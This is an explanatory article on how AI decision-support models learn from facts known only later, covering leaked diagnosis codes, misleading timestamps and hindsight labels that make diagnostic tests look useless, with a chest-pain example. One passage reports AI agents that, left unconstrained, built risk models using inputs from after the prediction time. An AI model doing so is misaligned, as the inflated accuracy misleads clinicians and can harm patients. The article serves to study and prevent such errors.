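# AI advice that ignores the information-gathering process behind human judgments

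## What goes wrong when advice rests on facts learned later?

For many decisions, people first gather information, by ordering a scan, asking a question or checking a log, and then act on what they find. Developers often train AI models to advise on such decisions, using records completed after the case ended. These records contain both the facts that led someone to look for more information and what they found. If developers treat the findings as known from the start, the model can learn to recommend the final action without the information-gathering step that justified it.

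Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department at 9:00 with chest pain. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking arteries in the lungs, and orders a CT scan of those arteries. The scan at 11:00 shows a clot, and at noon the doctor gives the patient an anticoagulant, or blood thinner.

Figures from a hospital in Catania give an idea of how uncertain this hypothetical patient's doctor would be at 9:00. In *Beyond the clot*, Lionetti, Castelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 659 emergency scans for suspected embolism and found a clot in 20.9% of them, and in 24.1% of those where chest pain was the main symptom. Of the 521 scans without a clot, 72% showed something else that could explain the symptoms, most often an infection such as pneumonia (28%) or signs of heart failure (18%). About 1% showed a tear or a bleed in the wall of the aorta, for which a blood thinner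 can be dangerous. So among patients whom doctors thought worth scanning, roughly three in four who look like this one on arrival have no clot.

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples that pair inputs, the facts the model receives, with a label, the answer it should give. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. Afterwards, a user supplies new inputs and the model gives an answer. This procedure doesn't check whether a person could have reached the labelled answer from the inputs alone.

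Suppose that a developer wants a model to advise doctors when patients arrive, and makes this training row from the patient's record:

| Inputs, recorded at 9:00 | Label, recorded at 12:00 |
|---|---|
| Age 58, chest pain, pulse 105, oxygen saturation 93% | Blood thinner |

This row omits the scan. A model trained on enough rows like it can learn that chest pain with a fast pulse calls for a blood thinner. It would then advise the next doctor, at 9:00, to treat immediately without a scan.

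How bad the advice gets depends on which patients the developer includes. If the data set covers only patients with confirmed clots, nearly every label will be "blood thinner", and the model will lean toward treating. If it covers everyone who went for a scan with chest pain, only about a quarter of the labels will be treatment, and the model will lean against treating. At 9:00 the doctor ordered a scan instead of deciding whether to treat, and neither data set has a label for that choice.

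Doctors who start treatment early still do the scan. *Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager, 2026), the joint guideline of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eight other societies, recommends imaging to confirm or exclude a clot when its estimated probability is above 50%, or when the blood level of D-dimer, a fragment of dissolving clots, is high. It also describes starting a blood thinner during the wait as reasonable if the probability is high and the patient has no raised risk of bleeding. A low D-dimer can make the scan unnecessary. According to *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (de Wit, 2026), a value below an age-adjusted threshold effectively excludes an embolism in adults at low or intermediate probability. A doctor who skips the scan for this reason has the result of another test, which the model trained on the row above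 lacks.

### Decision time and information set

The decision time is the moment at which someone makes a choice and for which the model would give advice. For the choice between scanning and treating it is 9:00, and for the choice of drug it is noon. The information set is everything the decision-maker could have seen by the decision time, and nothing that arrived later. If a(i) is the time at which fact i became visible, the information set at decision time t is

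I(t) = { all facts i with a(i) ≤ t }.

Later information is any fact that became available only after t, the time of the decision. The scan result is later information for the 9:00 decision but ordinary evidence for the noon decision, so an auditor has to sort the record into usable and unusable facts separately for each decision.

The clot was presumably already in the patient's lungs at 9:00, but it was not in the information set because nobody could see it until 11:00. Blood results raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A nurse may draw the sample at 9:10, the laboratory may produce a value at 9:40, and the doctor's screen may show it at 9:50; only the last of these times counts. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call the decision time the "query time" in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, and warn that collection, result and visibility can be hours apart. They also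 reject reading an earlier value off the final version of a database.

Outside medicine, the same rule may also need to account for evidence going out of date. Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, simulated faults in a chemical plant, where an operator has to choose between investigating and repairing while the process drifts towards a shutdown. Evidence counts from the moment it arrives, but it later expires. The result of tracing a network link, for example, stays valid for about 15 minutes. The decision models in the simulation use only evidence that is still valid, although expired evidence remains part of what the operator has seen and still bears on which cause is more likely.

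### Four places where later information can sit

Information learned after a decision can appear in a model's inputs, in the action or cost used as its label, in what the labeler knows, or in the outcome the model predicts. A developer may properly have the model predict a later outcome, provided that the inputs include only information available when the decision was made. In the other three places, later information distorts the advice or its evaluation.

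The most familiar case is a later fact among the model's inputs. Say the developer adds to the 9:00 row the diagnosis code for pulmonary embolism, which hospital staff finalised after the patient went home. This is temporal label leakage, which means using facts as model inputs that reveal the outcome but were not yet available at the decision time. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who is admitted to hospital for unspecified abdominal pain and dies days later, after appendicitis, septic shock and a cardiac arrest. A model that receives the codes for all these events will easily "predict" the death, but on the day of admission only the abdominal pain is known.

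An input can reflect a doctor's thinking without being leakage. If the doctor orders the scan at 9:20, the order is known by 9:30, and a model may use it for a prediction made then. Yang and colleagues treat reliance on such inputs as a separate problem, because the prediction then depends on somebody already suspecting a clot and may not be as accurate for patients in whom nobody suspects one yet.

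In the training row above, the inputs are sound but the label is wrong, because the developer has paired inputs that leave out the scan result with the noon treatment, which depended on it. Scores can go wrong in the same way. A simulator might score every action open to the doctor at 9:00 with the clot fixed as a fact. Treating at once helps the patient, while scanning first looks like pure delay because it leads to the same treatment three hours later. Ruzbahani calls such scores hindsight labels, since they rate an action with the true state of the case already known. A belief label instead averages the action's score over the states still possible at the decision time, weighted by their probability. For this patient, the average would include pneumonia, heart failure and the occasional torn aorta, where an immediate blood thinner brings no benefit or does harm.

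Hindsight costs need not mislead, however. Ruzbahani proves that the two kinds of label have the same average for any given inputs, provided that the probabilities are correct and the simulated alternatives are faithful. A model that predicts the cost of each action in effect averages over many patients who look alike at 9:00, so it is trained toward the right values, though on noisier data. The problem arises when someone picks the best action for each patient with the cause already known, then uses that choice as the label or as the standard for grading advice. The scan would rarely be the best action by that standard, because the cause is already known.

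The person labeling a decision can bring in later information even when the row contains none. Suppose a senior doctor labels the 9:00 decision by hand, using a chart that ends with the discovery of the clot. Because she knows the result, she may think the clot was more obvious than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and mark the wait for the scan as a mistake. An auditor who checked every input and time stamp would find nothing wrong, because the later fact entered only through the doctor's judgment.

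Now give the model a different task: at 9:00, estimate the probability that the scan will show a clot. Here the 11:00 result is the proper label, because only what happened can settle how good a forecast was. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train a language model in this way on news events. The model receives articles published up to a time t and gives a probability p that some event will happen. Once the event has resolved, the model earns

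reward = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On average the reward is highest when p matches the true frequency among cases that look alike at time t. For chest-pain patients with the Catania odds, a model that always answers 0.24 averages about −0.55 per patient, and one that always answers 0.99 averages about −3.50. The later fact trains the model to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and an estimate of 24% leaves the doctor a reason to scan. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Turtel and colleagues cut the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, by 27%.

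Even if later facts are removed from its inputs, a language model may have learned the outcome during its earlier training on text. Turtel and colleagues therefore train only on events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when that text ends.

### Two failures that look similar

A model may also lack facts that the human had at the time. The doctor at 9:00 saw the patient's colour, heard how the pain began and perhaps learned of a recent long flight. If nobody typed this in, no model trained on the record can use it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) points out that MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital, contains no note written by the emergency doctor during the visit. The remedy for missing facts is to record more, whereas information learned later has to be removed. An evaluator can easily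 confuse the two problems, because a model may do badly on arrival facts alone either because it no longer has a leaked diagnosis or because it never had the conversation at the bedside.

Out-of-date knowledge is a separate problem. On February 19, the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) announced a new system for classifying the severity of an embolism. A model whose training text ends in 2025 cannot apply that system, even if its developers carefully cut off each patient's inputs at 9:00. Giving the model the new guideline would fix this, but it would not put the missing scan back into the training row.

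### What researchers have measured, simulated and argued

The best measurements are of the information given to models, and they use real hospital records. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 published models that predict an event within a hospital stay, and found that 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models different versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases. The models picked the right diagnosis group in 25.4% of cases when given arrival information, 39.7% when given benchmark-style summaries, and 45.3% when given the histories in discharge summaries. The arrival version also lacks the bedside conversation, so the gap between its score and the others is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

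AI agents that build risk models on their own can make the same mistake. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LeakBench*, a suite of synthetic and real hospital data. Without constraints, two current models chose inputs from after the prediction time in 10 of 10 runs. They did so in none of 10 runs when the instructions explicitly set the cutoff at admission. The result varies by model, as a run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided such inputs under both conditions.

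Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, used benchmark cases to compare looking for evidence with recognising it afterwards. GPT-5.5 diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases correctly after making three requests for evidence. In another test, the model read each completed case without the diagnosis and chose the three most useful facts. A fresh call to the model then read those facts and diagnosed 73.5% of cases correctly. The difference shows how much harder it is to choose a test before its result is known, but the experiment did not train a model on either kind of evidence.

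The main numbers behind the claim that hindsight makes tests look worthless come from simulation. In Ruzbahani's simulated chemical plant, gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions when the labels assumed the cause was known. Under belief labels, it was best in 15.5% of decisions where two faults looked alike, and in 33.1% of such decisions in a set of harder incidents without a backup channel. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the low ones cover every decision and the high ones cover only the ambiguous cases.

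The claim that a skewed label can lead a doctor to skip a scan rests on theory. Decision analysis explains why a test can be worth its cost before anyone knows the result, and research on imitation explains what a learner loses by copying someone who had more information. Neither Ruzbahani nor the medical studies followed doctors or plant operators who acted on such advice.

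## How do later facts get into a model's inputs?

Later facts mostly get into a training row by accident. Hospitals keep databases for care and billing, and these usually hold only the latest version of each entry, so a query for one visit returns facts from before and after the decision together. To avoid temporal label leakage, a developer has to separate them.

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich gave an early formal account of the problem in *Leakage in data mining* (2011). Under their no-time-machine requirement, an input is legitimate only if it belongs to the information set, meaning that the person using the model could observe it at the moment of prediction. This requirement is hard to apply because many databases don't store when a fact became visible, or store some other time instead.

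### Codes that staff assign after discharge

Hospitals describe each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after the patient has left. To see how much these codes reveal about whether a patient died, Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or medicines. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of those admissions (2.0%) ended in death.

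The best of their three models, a logistic regression, reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The other two models, which combine many decision trees, scored 0.971 and 0.973. All three beat published models that used the same data plus much of the rest of the record.

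The codes with the most weight explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113, and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The tree-based models relied heavily on palliative care, do-not-resuscitate status and acute respiratory failure. A doctor who knows that a patient is brain dead does not need a model to predict death. A less obvious predictor, a superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in one of the tree-based models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff who record such a minor injury are probably caring for a stable patient.

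However, the 0.976 reflects both diagnoses known at admission and diagnoses added later. Diabetes and high blood pressure often carry over from earlier visits, and a broken leg is known on arrival. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the diagnoses known at admission, so their figure doesn't measure the size of the leak.

American hospitals also flag each code to show whether the condition was present on admission. Keeping only the codes flagged as present can still let in later facts, because coders assign the flag after the code, and it records whether the patient had the condition on admission, not whether anyone knew about it then. The clot in the chest-pain example would be flagged as present, although nobody could see it until the scan.

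Ramadan and colleagues found such codes in 37 of 92 published models when they reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies, 50 for each of two versions of MIMIC. The documentation for both versions includes an explicit warning against using an admission's codes in this way. Because the review covers only well-cited papers that use one family of databases from one hospital, the 40% rate may not hold for hospital models in general. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data are no better, but say they have no evidence for this. The count also doesn't show how much each of the 37 models depended on the codes. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a review of kidney-disease models, also lists inputs from after the prediction date among four recurring kinds of leakage.

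### Overwritten values and misleading time stamps

A plausible but wrong time stamp is harder to notice than a missing one on a diagnosis code, because it can pass every automatic filter. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes more than forty ways hospital data can mislead a developer, several of which involve time.

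Some fields change after their first entry. A laboratory result, for example, may go through a preliminary version, an update, a technician's check and a specialist's final approval. Most record systems keep no full history of such changes, and developers rarely receive the history that exists. In the chest-pain patient's record, a nurse might enter "chest pain" as the working diagnosis at 8:58, and the doctor might replace it with "pulmonary embolism" at 11:20. If the database keeps only the new diagnosis and the time of the first entry, the embolism appears to have been diagnosed at 8:58, and the developer feeds it to the model. If the database keeps the time of the last change instead, a filter that removes everything entered after 9:00 drops the field, and the model loses the "chest pain" that was on the screen at 9:00.

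Other entries carry a time earlier than when staff made them. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who enters a wound-care observation at 10:13 but dates it 8:20, her estimate of when she saw the patient. A filter that keeps entries dated before 9:00 would include it, even though she hadn't entered it by then. Software can also backdate entries by default. If a nurse finishes a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, the system may stamp it 8:00, the planned time. A column with many entries at exactly 8:00:00 is therefore a warning sign. Codes for procedures such as inserting a catheter carry the time of the procedure, but staff sometimes add them after discharge, when they review the bill.

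Albu and colleagues recommend using different times for inputs and outcomes. An input should be dated by when the system registered it, because a model in use can't have it sooner. An outcome worked out from laboratory values, such as the onset of kidney injury, should be dated by the time of the blood sample, because that better reflects the patient's actual condition. The sample and registration times can be far apart. For example, a positive result for bacteria in the blood often arrives more than a day after the nurse draws the sample.

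If the database gives only a date, the cautious choice is to use the latest possible time, which is the end of the day for a medication order and the end of the admission for a diagnosis code. This leaves out some facts that doctors had when they made their decisions. A developer could instead set the time of every medication order to 12:00, because nearly all arrive before noon, and accept that the few later ones will enter the model's inputs too early.

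### Totals and uneven cut-off points

Some inputs summarise a period that hasn't ended when the model makes its prediction. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita report such a leak in their earlier work. Their model predicted, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. Its inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay. At hour 48 nobody knows how long a patient will stay, and longer stays go with higher mortality. Without this input, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 in one version of the model and from 0.840 to 0.820 in another. The researchers changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time, so the leak may not account for the whole drop.

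The point at which a developer cuts off each patient's record can also reveal the answer, even if every value in it has the correct timestamp. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common design for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer keeps the record from admission to onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the record of the whole stay for those who don't. Events that typically come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in the second group, and the model can learn that they mean "no sepsis". The time since admission gives the same hint. When the model is in use, records can't be cut this way because nobody knows in advance which patients will develop sepsis.

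Case-control studies have a related weakness called temporal bias (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Temporal bias in case-control design*). These studies compare people who had an event with people who did not, often using data from a fixed interval before the event. But nobody knows the date of the event in advance, so researchers can count back from it only after the event has happened. Early research on Lyme disease, published in 1976, started from patients with arthritis and connected their illness with a ring-shaped rash, but missed the tick bite that came earlier. A doctor who relied on this research would have had no reason to worry about a patient with a fresh bite.

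Yuan and colleagues chose an extreme case, predicting childbirth from a national database of insurance claims, to show how much damage this can do. They trained models on one month of records from three months before each delivery, along with matched records of women who did not give birth. The models did well on test data selected in the same way, because the women who would deliver were already six months pregnant. The researchers then gave the same models everyone's January records and asked who would give birth that year. The models did much worse, since women who deliver in late autumn are barely pregnant in January, if at all. Models trained on January records scored in between. A complex neural network did better than logistic regression on the artificial task but worse on the realistic one.

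Temporal bias can also make a test look better than it is. In a large international study, researchers measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, when heart attack patients arrived at hospital. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found if researchers had measured these patients at random earlier times. If the protein had risen gradually, its association with heart attacks would have been between 17% and 64% of the reported size. The range is wide because nobody took the earlier measurements, so Yuan and colleagues had to assume how the protein rose. Someone deciding whether to order this blood test for a healthy person could easily expect too much from it.

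### Why a ban on later data is not enough

The no-time-machine requirement settles whether a fact was visible, but a developer also has to decide which moments, users and patients the model is for. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues (2023) argue that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than this rule allows. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, and give examples of appropriate and inappropriate leakage from real clinical models.

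The chest-pain case shows how each of these could matter. Cadence matters because a model that runs once, on arrival, can't use the scan, while a model that runs every hour can use it from 11:00. The hourly model's accuracy at noon is then no evidence of its accuracy at 9:00, and an average over the day would hide the difference. Perspective matters because a hospital counting last year's embolisms is looking back and can use discharge codes freely, while a doctor with a patient in front of her can't.

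Applicability concerns the patients and situations for which a prediction would be useful. Albu and colleagues mention models that predict death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. All the inputs may be available by the time of the prediction, but the staff already know the outcome. If an evaluation includes many such moments, the model scores higher but is no more useful. A scan order is a milder case. It is also available in time, but it shows that a doctor already suspects a clot.

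### Finding a leak one input at a time

The first clue is often a result that looks too good. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of why engineering students drop out, the first models were implausibly perfect. The researchers traced this to two administrative variables recorded after the outcome, removed them and rebuilt the data. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticised a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure very accurately from inputs that included drugs for the condition.

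Developers can also list the inputs a model depends on most and check whether any is surprisingly predictive. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bacteria in the blood during the current stay. If its top predictor is a *history* of such infections, a faulty database query has probably included the current infection in that history. This check works best on large leaks. The length-of-stay leak added only about 0.02 to the AUROC, and a score of 0.853 would not have looked suspicious. Uddin and colleagues found that leak by auditing the inputs directly.

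A developer who suspects an input can remove it and retrain the model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten kinds of model on a telephone survey of 442,067 American adults to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89, in line with dozens of earlier studies. The researchers then removed two inputs that often follow a heart attack: a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan. The AUROC fell to about 0.84 for all ten models. Another measure, which depends on how many of the people a model flags have actually had a heart attack, fell from about 0.42 to 0.26.

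Such surveys appeal to developers because they are cheap and don't require a doctor's visit, but part of the accuracy came from a scan and a diagnosis, which do. The ten models ranged from simple regression to recent foundation models for tables, and all lost nearly the same amount of accuracy, so a better algorithm would not have helped. But the experiment doesn't prove that the two facts always came too late. Some respondents may have had the scan before the heart attack, and removing a strong legitimate input also lowers accuracy, so a developer still has to find out when each fact became known.

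Free-text notes are harder to check because one note can contain both findings and plans. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 spine operations and trained a language model to predict whether the patient would go home the next day. They had already filtered the notes by time, but they found, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, that the model relied on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Surgeons had written things like "likely home" on the day of the operation.

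The researchers replaced the most influential of these words with a blank marker and retrained the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the share of next-day discharges it found fell from 68% to 57%. But its probabilities became more accurate, with the Brier score improving from 0.093 to 0.071. The researchers did not also try masking random words, so it isn't clear how much of these changes came from the words they chose. Masking also leaves gaps that a reader can fill. In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow".

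These words may not be leakage, since a plan the surgeon wrote before the model runs is in the information set. The time filter may be a bigger problem. For patients who went home the next day, it kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onward, so a long stay could still include several days of notes. The point where each record ends would then depend on the outcome, as in the sepsis design that Lasko and colleagues describe.

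In a companion study, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), Cho, Sutari and colleagues combined masked notes with other patient data. At the usual cut-off of 50%, three tree-based models then predicted that nobody would go home the next day, although they still ranked patients well. The masking may not be the only cause. The reported figures imply that about 4% of patients in this evaluation went home the next day, compared with 22% in the evaluation before masking, and models rarely assign a probability above 50% to such a rare outcome.

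### What authors have to report

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on reporting clinical prediction models, asks authors to define each input and state how and when it was measured. PROBAST, a checklist for judging such studies, has asked more directly since 2019 whether all inputs are available when people would use the model. PROBAST+AI extended the checklist to machine learning in 2025. If a blood sample is drawn at 9:10 and the result reaches the doctor's screen at 9:50, an author could truthfully report 9:10 as the time of measurement, and a reader would not see the leak when a prediction for 9:30 uses that result.

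Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend that every article include a short variable availability statement. It would give the source of each class of input, the assumptions about its timing, and how these fit the intended use. They also advise developers to go by the time at which the record system stored each item. For the model that advises on the chest-pain patient at 9:00, such a statement might look like this:

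| Input | Source | When the doctor can see it | Use at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, oxygen saturation | Arrival record | 9:00 | Yes |
| D-dimer | Laboratory system | 9:50, on release | No |
| Working diagnosis | Field that staff overwrite | Unknown for earlier versions | Only with a history of changes |
| Diagnosis code for embolism | Billing system | After discharge | No |

A statement of this kind gives a reviewer something definite to check, though it doesn't prove that the data are clean. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for children in intensive care, similarly counts it as a mark of quality when a study states the moment of prediction and the gap before the outcome, and then enforces both.

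### What the leak does to advice

When a doctor uses the model, a leaked field is either empty or provisional. Suppose that a developer trains a model on chest-pain patients, 24% of whom have a clot, and includes the discharge code for embolism among the inputs. Assume, for illustration, that coders enter this code for 95% of patients with a clot and, by mistake, for 1% of those without. On the finished records the code alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. The model learns that a patient with the code has a 97% chance of a clot, and that for a patient without it the chance is

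P(clot | no code) = (0.24 × 0.05) / (0.24 × 0.05 + 0.76 × 0.99) ≈ 0.016.

At 9:00 nobody has coded anything. In a typical table of codes, a blank looks the same as "no embolism", so the model gives every patient a 1.6% chance of a clot when the true figure is 24%. Its AUROC falls to 0.5, and the low estimate leads doctors away from the scan. But if a nurse enters "embolism" as the suspected diagnosis and the software treats it as the final code, the model outputs 97%, and the doctor may give a blood thinner without ordering the scan.

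The model's apparent accuracy depended on the scan, because coders entered the embolism code after a scan had shown the clot. If doctors stopped ordering scans, that accuracy would disappear. A hospital manager who saw only the 0.97 might wrongly conclude that the model does nearly as well as a scan and that most patients could go without one. To find out whether the model could spare anyone a scan, the developer would have to evaluate it on the fields as they stood at 9:00.

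## Why do tests look useless in hindsight?

Whether a test is worth its price depends on what people know before they see the result. If each training label names the action that looks best once the cause is known, a model can learn to skip scans, even if the developer has cleaned every input.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard set out the standard calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the fall in expected loss from seeing a test result before acting, less the cost of the test:

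VOI = min_a E[L(a)] − E_r[ min_a E[L(a) | r] ] − c

Here L(a) is the loss from action a, r is the test result, c is the cost of the test, and E is the average over whatever is still unknown. The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the test. The second is the expected loss when the decision-maker sees the result and then picks the best action for it.

Suppose a problem has two possible causes, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and each has its own treatment. The right treatment costs nothing, the wrong one costs 100, and a perfect test costs 5. Without the test, the better choice is to treat for A, which loses 30 on average, while treating for B loses 70. With the test, nobody chooses the wrong treatment, so the average loss from treatment falls to 0. After subtracting the cost of the test, the value of information is 30 − 0 − 5 = 25.

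A less reliable test is worth less. If it is right 90% of the time whichever cause is present, someone who follows its result still chooses the wrong treatment in 10% of cases and loses 10 on average. The test then saves 20 on average, so no one should pay more than 20 for it.

The value also falls as the decision-maker becomes surer of the cause. The table gives the value of each test at a price of 5:

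| Probability of A | Average loss without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a 90% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| 0.97 | 3 | −2 | −5 |

The perfect test stops being worth its price once A is more than 95% likely, and the 90% test stops being worth its price once A is more than 85% likely. Above 90%, the less reliable test would be useless even if it were free, because A would still be the more likely cause after a result pointing to B, and the treatment would stay the same. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section on such decisions, gives a similar example in which knowing whether someone has tampered with a fire alarm has no value for deciding whether to check for smoke.

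Leaving its cost aside, a test cannot raise the expected loss of someone who uses the result well. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) prove this in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* by noting that the decision-maker can always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes the decision-maker updates correctly on the result and then picks the best action given it. A "compulsive loser" who reads the result correctly and then picks the worst action would be better off without it. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow dispute that free information is always worth having, and argue that looking first is rational only as a way to make the action depend on the answer. When someone simulates decisions to produce labels, the label for a test likewise depends on what the simulated person does with the result.

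### Why the test never wins a single case

After the cause has come out, the costs in the two-cause example look like this:

| True cause | Treat for A | Treat for B | Test, then treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% of cases) | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| B (30% of cases) | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 30 | 70 | 5 |

In each of the first two rows, giving the right treatment without testing costs 0, while testing first costs 5. Testing first is second best in every case, but it has by far the lowest average cost.

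A developer could train a model on these cases in two ways. The first is to label each case with the action that loses least in that case. Then 70% of the labels are "treat for A", 30% are "treat for B", and none are "test". If all the cases look alike beforehand, a model that gives the most common label always treats for A and loses 30 on average. A model that samples its answers in the same proportions as the labels, as a language model may do, loses 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42. More data does not help, because none of the new cases would be labeled "test" either. Training a model to copy a demonstrator who knows more than it does can have the same effect.

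The second way is to train the model to predict the cost of each action and then recommend the action with the lowest prediction. Each cost still comes from a case with a known cause, but the model can't distinguish the A cases from the B cases, so its best prediction for each action is the average cost. The averages are 30, 70 and 5, and the model recommends the test because its average is 5.

The two methods differ in whether they average first or choose first:

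E[ min_a L(a) ] ≤ min_a E[ L(a) ]

On the left, the action can change from case to case, as if someone knew the cause each time. On the right, the same action has to be used for all the cases that look alike. For the two treatments alone, the left side is 0 and the right side is 30. A perfect test is worth 30, the difference between the two sides, because it lets people match the treatment to the cause. Anyone who labels cases with the best action in hindsight is assuming that people already know the cause without testing.

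Choosing the best action for each outcome before averaging can mislead even when there is no test to skip. In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sailor who has to pick a route before seeing the wind. In a west wind (51% probability), the first route takes 50 units of time and the second takes 51. In an east wind, the first takes 100 and the second takes 1. The first route averages 74.5 units and the second 26.5. A model trained on the faster route in each case would learn to take the first route, which is slower on average.

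Evaluations can go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator counts how often advice matches the best action in hindsight, always treating for A scores 70% and always testing scores 0%. If the evaluator adds up the costs instead, testing does better, with a cost of 5 compared to 30 for always treating for A. Both evaluations use the same hindsight costs, but the first ignores how large they are.

### What the averages depend on

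Predicting costs works only if the costs are right, and the cost of a test depends on what happens afterwards. In a simulation, whoever acts after the test must use its result and must not know the true cause from any other source.

Suppose a simulator mistakenly lets the simulated doctor see the true cause at the second step, and the doctor also has the option of waiting for an hour at a cost of 1. Waiting reveals nothing, so its real average cost is 1 + 30 = 31. In this simulator it costs only 1, because the doctor always treats correctly after the hour. The 90% test also looks too good, with a cost of 5 instead of 15. So hindsight can make tests look worthless, but it can also make a poor test look as good as a perfect one, or make waiting look better than both.

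The opposite mistake is to simulate a doctor who orders the test but ignores the result and treats for A. Testing then has a total cost of 5 + 30 = 35 and looks worse than treating at once. Both simulations compute the average correctly but use the wrong costs.

The developer also needs to score the outcome of every action in every case. In a simulator, the developer can try each action from the same starting point, but a hospital record shows only what happened after the action the doctor took. If doctors skip the scan mainly for patients who are obviously well, a plain average of the recorded outcomes will make skipping look safe for everyone.

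The error measure used in training can also make a test look useless. Squared error leads a model to predict the average cost, while absolute error leads it to predict the median. Treating for A costs nothing in 70% of cases, so its median cost is 0, which is less than the test's cost of 5. The Huber loss, a common compromise, treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. If the switch comes at an error of 10, the best prediction for treating for A is about 4.3, and the model again skips the test. Testing is justified by the rare mistakes with a high cost, and both absolute error and the Huber loss give these too little weight. If each label already averaged over the two causes, it would be 30 in every case and this problem would not arise.

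### Hindsight in planning programs

Researchers in automated planning encountered the problem of assuming that later steps are chosen with full knowledge of the future long before anyone applied it to training labels. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) presents a planner based on hindsight optimization, which samples many possible futures, works out the best plan for each as if that future were known in advance, and averages the results for each possible first step. The planner beat several others on many problems, but the paper also includes examples where the approach goes wrong. The averages are too optimistic because real decision-makers don't know the future when they choose their later steps.

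Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program, which first appeared in 1998, chooses cards by treating hidden information as known. Bridge players cannot see their opponents' cards, so the program deals the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fit the bidding and play so far (Ginsberg, 2011, *GIB*). It scores every possible card on each deal as if all hands were face up, and then plays the card with the best total.

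Ginsberg describes a hand with four ways to play. The first works if the opponent on one side holds a certain queen, and the second works if the other opponent holds it. The third postpones the guess, and the fourth works wherever the queen is. The program correctly rates the first two at 50% and the fourth at 100%. But it also rates postponing at 100%, because in every sampled deal the queen's location is visible by the time the guess is due, so it picks at random between postponing and the fourth play. Postponing has the same flaw as waiting for an hour in the careless simulator.

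According to Ginsberg, the method "never suggests" a play whose purpose is to gather information, although it sometimes gathers some by accident when it postpones a decision. The program still played very well, solving 100 of 180 problems in a commercial training set, against 33 for a rival program, and finishing twelfth in a 1998 contest against 34 of the world's best card players. Some of its mistakes came from failing to gather information, but more came from failing to combine several chances of winning. Ginsberg later replaced the method for the side trying to make its contract, but kept it for defence.

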